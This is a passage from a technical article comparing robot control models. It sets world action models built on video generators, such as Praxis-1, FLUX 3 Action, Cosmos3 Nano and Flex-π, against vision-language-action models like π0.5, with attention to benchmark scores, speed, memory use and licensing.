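The times for FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos3 Nano come from Black Forest Labs, which ran both at 8-bit precision on a B200. Yan and colleagues timed Flex-π per plan on their own setup, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

### How the rivals became robot policies

FLUX 3 Action starts from a model that learned from images, video and sound together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) argues that each of these records only part of an event and that they constrain one another, since a sound has to match the impact that caused it. Video still dominates the training, with video prediction taking over 95% of the total computation according to *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026). The finished robot policy receives only camera images, the robot's state and an instruction, so sound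 can help it only through what the network learned earlier.

The company then trains the model on video and actions together before fine-tuning it for a particular robot and its command format. Training on actions could damage what a video model has already learned, a risk that also applies to Praxis-1. Black Forest Labs checked for this in a large training run of FLUX 3. Human ratings of its generated video fell by up to 10% after the company added action prediction, but had recovered fully after 3,500 training steps. Evidently, one network can both generate video and predict actions. The test measured only video quality, not how much learning from video improves the actions.

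A further stage makes the model faster. Video generators often run the network twice at each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the result follows the instruction more closely. This technique, called guidance, doubles the computation. Black Forest Labs trained one version of FLUX 3 Action to produce the guided result in one pass per step, and it averages 42.2% on RoboLab-120. Another version denoises in a single step and averages 38.3%, still slightly above Cosmos3 Nano.

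Cosmos3 Nano is a broader model that can write text as well as generate video, and NVIDIA says it keeps these abilities when it is turned into a policy. Along with its actions, the policy can output a video predicting what the robot's cameras will see as it carries them out. If a grasp fails and the video shows the gripper missing the cup, the plan was bad. If the video shows a successful grasp, the model probably predicted the effects of its commands incorrectly.

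NVIDIA has also released the policy's training datasets and recipe, so an outside lab can repeat or change more of the process than it can with Praxis-1. NVIDIA's terms permit commercial use, and the model card for the 4-billion-parameter version, *Cosmos3 Edge Policy DROID* (2026), lists the licence as OpenMDW 1.1.

### What Flex-π adds to video

Most world action models predict only future camera images. Yan and colleagues argue that this gives a network no explicit signal about 3D shape or about which pixels belong to which object. A gripper can close around a real mug but not a photograph of one, even though the two can look almost the same on camera.

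Flex-π therefore also predicts a pointmap and a set of object features. A pointmap is a grid like an image, but each pixel stores a position in space instead of a colour. The object features are numbers that describe what each patch of the image contains. Existing networks (Depth Anything 3 and DINOv3) compute both from ordinary camera images, so the robot needs no depth sensor. The researchers found that the encoder of Wan 2.2, which was trained only on colour video, can compress pointmaps and restore them almost without loss, so they could reuse it instead of training a new one.

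To test these additions, the researchers trained versions of the model on five simulated two-arm tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. Adding object features to video raised success by 6.8%, and adding pointmaps raised it by a further 20%. During normal training, the model must also predict the future of inputs hidden from it, such as future geometry from colour images alone. Removing this requirement cut success by 21%.

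Flex-π can skip any of these predictions to save time, but doing so lowers its success rate when demonstrations are scarce. In the same five tasks, with colour images as the only input, one trained model succeeded in 40.2% of attempts when it generated only actions, which took about 60 milliseconds. Generating video as well raised success to 60.4%. Generating everything raised it only slightly further, to 63.8%, and took about 193 milliseconds.

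With plenty of data, the gain almost disappears. On 50 simulated tasks with 27,500 demonstrations, both modes averaged 94.6%. The model card for one Flex-π checkpoint lists 98.4% for actions only and 98.5% for everything on LIBERO, a test on which most recent policies score above 95%. If Praxis-1 behaves like Flex-π, skipping the video is riskier for a developer who adapts it with 50 demonstrations than for one who has thousands.

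### What "up to 3.95x faster" means

This claim, from September, compares FLUX 3 Action with Cosmos3 Nano and doesn't involve Praxis-1. Black Forest Labs ran both models at 8 bits, and FLUX 3 Action was 1.52 to 3.95 times as fast, depending on the processor and the version. On a B200, the version that averages 42.2% needs 0.048 seconds of computing for each second of robot motion, compared with 0.150 for Cosmos3 Nano, so it is about 3.1 times as fast.

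FLUX 3 Action's best version is not faster than the VLA π0.5, which needs only 0.032 seconds per second of motion on the same processor, even at 16 bits. The one-step version of FLUX 3 Action needs about half as much time, 0.015 seconds, but its success rate is around four points lower than the best version's.

Even that advantage depends on how one measures speed. FLUX 3 Action plans 2.13 seconds of motion at a time and π0.5 plans 1.0 second. A single plan therefore takes:

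- FLUX 3 Action, one step: 0.015 × 2.13 ≈ 0.032 seconds
- π0.5: 0.032 × 1.0 = 0.032 seconds

The robot waits just as long for each plan, and the gain comes entirely from using each plan for longer. This helps when the robot is moving boxes that nothing else disturbs. The advantage disappears if people keep reaching into the workspace and the robot has to replan every second.

Longer plans also mean fewer model runs for the same task. Praxis-1's 1.6-second plans require about 37 runs per minute, while FLUX 3 Action needs about 28 if the robot carries out each plan in full.

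### Is Praxis-1's size justified by its score?

Praxis-1 would complete about 40 more tasks in every 1,000 attempts than FLUX 3 Action, which averages 42.2%. That is about 7% fewer failures, but Praxis-1 has 3.9 times as many parameters. It also needs more memory. The RoboLab leaderboard lists about 70 GB for Praxis-1, while Le Fil IA gives FLUX 3 Action's memory use as 32 GB at 16 bits and 24 GB at 8 bits. At 8 bits, FLUX 3 Action can run on an RTX 5090 with memory left over.

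If Praxis-1 used all its parameters at every step and matched FLUX 3 Action in optimisations and tokens per second of motion, it would need roughly 0.048 × 3.9 ≈ 0.19 seconds of computing per second of motion on a B200. A 1.6-second plan would then take about 0.3 seconds. That is fast enough for many jobs, but a B200 is an expensive processor to dedicate to one arm.

On the benchmark alone, Praxis-1's size is hard to justify for simple tasks, where FLUX 3 Action did slightly better. It is easier to justify for long tasks, where Praxis-1 led by about 12 points, although that lead is based on only 17 tasks.

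FLUX 3 Action's weights are free only for non-commercial use, so a factory would need a separate agreement to use them. Among the models in the table whose terms clearly allow commercial use, the choice is between Praxis-1 and Cosmos3 Nano. Praxis-1 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Cosmos3 Nano and its success rate is 9.4 percentage points higher, which is a much better trade-off.

It is still unclear how much of Praxis-1's score comes from its size. Within NVIDIA's family, size seems to matter a great deal. The 4-billion-parameter Cosmos policy scores 22.9% and the 16-billion-parameter one 36.8%, and NVIDIA says it trained them the same way. But earlier training on varied action data accounted for almost nine points of the larger policy's score. Across families, a larger model can score lower than a smaller one. DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, scores 25.7%, while Lakeside, with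 5 billion, scores 51.0%.

The best test would be to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Praxis-1 on the same data. If it scored 44%, most developers would be better off with the smaller model.

### The case for world action models

Researchers disagree about whether robots should start from video models or from image-and-text models, and a 2026 workshop at CoRL, a robot-learning conference, was called "Do Robots Need World Models?" Stanford's *OpenWAM* won the workshop's award for best position paper. NVIDIA mentions a talk by its researcher Jim Fan whose idea others later summed up as "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models."

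The main argument for world action models is the one behind Praxis-1, that a video model has already learned something about how objects move, while a VLA has to learn this mostly from robot data. If this is right, a world action model should also make better use of varied data. Suppose a lab wants a robot to stack cups and has many recordings of robots pushing, dropping and tipping them. NVIDIA says a VLA often needs near-identical demonstrations of the task, because it learns to map an instruction to a movement. A world action model can also learn from the recordings of pushing, dropping and tipping, since each one shows how a cup moves.

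1X has a similar complaint about VLAs, saying they need tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to learn tasks that people find simple.

Flex-π provides some of the best evidence for this side. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it and several other policies on the same demonstrations of five tasks on a real two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to reassemble its own gripper using an electric screwdriver, with less than a millimetre of clearance. In another, it had to put a pen in a soft pencil case and zip it shut. Flex-π's average success rate across the five tasks was 3.5 times π0.5's. When fine-tuned on half the demonstrations, Flex-π still completed more of the work than any other policy did with all of them.

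Those results come from 10 to 20 attempts per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be luck. It is less clear that video pretraining caused them. The researchers also tested Fast-WAM, a world action model of similar size that predicts only ordinary video. It did so badly on the first tasks that they didn't try it on the two hardest. Starting from a video model is evidently not enough to do well on these tasks, and Flex-π's extra predictions may explain much of its lead.

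FLUX-mimic, which the robotics company mimic built with Black Forest Labs, attaches a small action decoder to FLUX 3's internal features and never generates video while the robot works. According to Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*, mimic reports 95% success at packing soft objects into kits, compared with 55% for an adapted π0.5. The comparison covers only one task, and mimic, which ran the test, sells one of the two systems.

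### The case for VLAs

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the VLA in Runway's comparison. It has 3.3 billion parameters. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action expert turns the result into about a second of movement by flow matching.

The main appeal of this design is the knowledge its language model learned from the web. A robot asked to fetch "something to open this parcel" has to figure out that scissors would work and a spoon would not. Text contains a lot of this knowledge, but a video generator may never have had to learn it, because its training captions usually name the object.

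Physical Intelligence protects this knowledge with a method called knowledge insulation, which keeps the action expert's training errors from updating the vision-language model. NVIDIA says in its review of the field that the method also sped up training and made the policy better at its tasks and at following instructions. This weakens the claim that VLAs inevitably lose what they learned before robot training.

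VLA developers can also answer the complaint about robot data. Physical Intelligence's *openpi* offers base models trained on more than 10,000 hours of it. Collecting that data was expensive, but a developer who downloads one of the models doesn't pay for the collection, just as a user of Praxis-1 doesn't pay for its video pretraining. The number of further demonstrations the model needs matters more to that developer than the hours already collected.

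VLAs also need less computing to run. According to Black Forest Labs, Cosmos3 Nano needs about 4.7 times as much computing as π0.5 for each second of motion. VLAs can need less memory too, even for fine-tuning. Hugging Face found that MolmoAct2, a VLA released in 2026, needs about 12 GB to run, 20 GB to fine-tune with LoRA on the language part, and 48 GB to fine-tune in full, all with small batches. Praxis-1 would need about 54 GB for its 16-bit weights alone.

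According to NVIDIA's review, developers have also largely converged on one recipe for VLAs, whereas world action models still come in several competing forms. A company that picks a VLA today is therefore less likely to end up with a design that developers later abandon.

### The VLAs missing from Runway's table

π0.5 dates from 2025 and is no longer a good stand-in for the best VLAs. Physical Intelligence has since produced π0.6 and π0.7. BiMind, a closed VLA, went from 33.3% on RoboLab-120 with version 0.1 to 49.2% with version 0.5, which puts it ahead of Praxis-1.

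Qwen-RobotManip is a strong newer example, pretrained on about 38,100 hours of robot data. Yan and colleagues list its better version at 93.9% on the 50 simulated two-arm tasks, compared with 79.8% for π0.5 and 94.6% for Flex-π. On LIBERO-Plus, the same version scores 91.4%, compared with 88.6% for Flex-π.

The only policies still ahead of Flex-π on LIBERO-Plus combine a strong vision-language model with 76 times as much robot data. The Flex-π team thinks that better semantic reasoning and more robot data would improve its model too, which is a concession to VLAs. But Flex-π came within three points of those policies with only 500 hours of robot data, which supports part of the team's case for world action models.

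### Why released models can't settle the dispute

Praxis-1 beats π0.5, a VLA, by 18 points on RoboLab-120, but it has eight times as many parameters and came out a year later. π0.5 scores 28.0%, above the 22.9% of the world action model closest to it in size, NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Cosmos policy. GR00T N1.6, a VLA with about 3 billion parameters, scores only 7.2%. It is nearly the same size as π0.5, yet the 20.8-point gap between them is larger than the gap between Praxis-1 and π0.5.

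Robot data can have an equally large effect. Qwen-RobotManip's standard version scores 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus, but 78.3% without its robot pretraining. Both versions start from the same type of model, yet the difference of almost 11 points is bigger than the gap of about three points between Flex-π and π0.5 on the same test.

Tuning models equally for a comparison is hard. Flex-π needs at least ten passes through the demonstrations on its real-world tasks, because it has more to learn than a policy that predicts only actions. Stopping every model after five passes would therefore put it at a disadvantage. If each team tuned its own model and ran rivals at default settings, the results would favour that team's model.

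Some studies do hold most of these things fixed, but they answer narrower questions. Stanford's *OpenWAM* started the same policy from a video model and from random weights, and found a large benefit from starting with the video model. NVIDIA's review cites DreamZero and Fast-WAM as showing that world action models do best when they keep predicting video during robot training. Flex-π's tests show what a policy gains from generating video while the robot is working. None of these studies tests the same policy starting from an image-and-text model, which is the comparison the dispute is about.

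A direct test would compare two networks of equal size, one pretrained on video and the other on images and text, using the same action expert and robot demonstrations. Researchers would also need to score physically difficult tasks, such as folding a cloth, separately from tasks that are hard to understand, such as choosing a tool for an unfamiliar job, because a single average could hide that each network is better at a different kind of task.

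Even this test's result could depend on whether researchers give the two models equal size or equal time per plan. A world action model that generates video does far more computing per plan than a VLA of the same size, so with equal time the VLA could be several times larger. Equal size is fairer for learning what video teaches, but a robot maker with one processor on board would care more about equal time.

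### Combining the two

Developers are already mixing the approaches. Along with its instruction, π0.7 can take an image of the desired result, which a video model could supply. According to NVIDIA's review, using such an image makes choosing actions more direct and speeds up training. Conversely, Cosmos 3 puts a text-writing reasoner beside its video generator. OASIS WAM, a closed system that pairs a vision-language model with a world action model, scores 39.0% on RoboLab-120.

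Separate models can also handle planning and control. Black Forest Labs had large reasoning models plan while a fast policy moved the robot, and reports that faster control gave up to 54% more success per dollar. If Praxis-1 were the fast policy in such a system, its speed would matter more than its grasp of language, because the reasoning model costs money while the arm moves.
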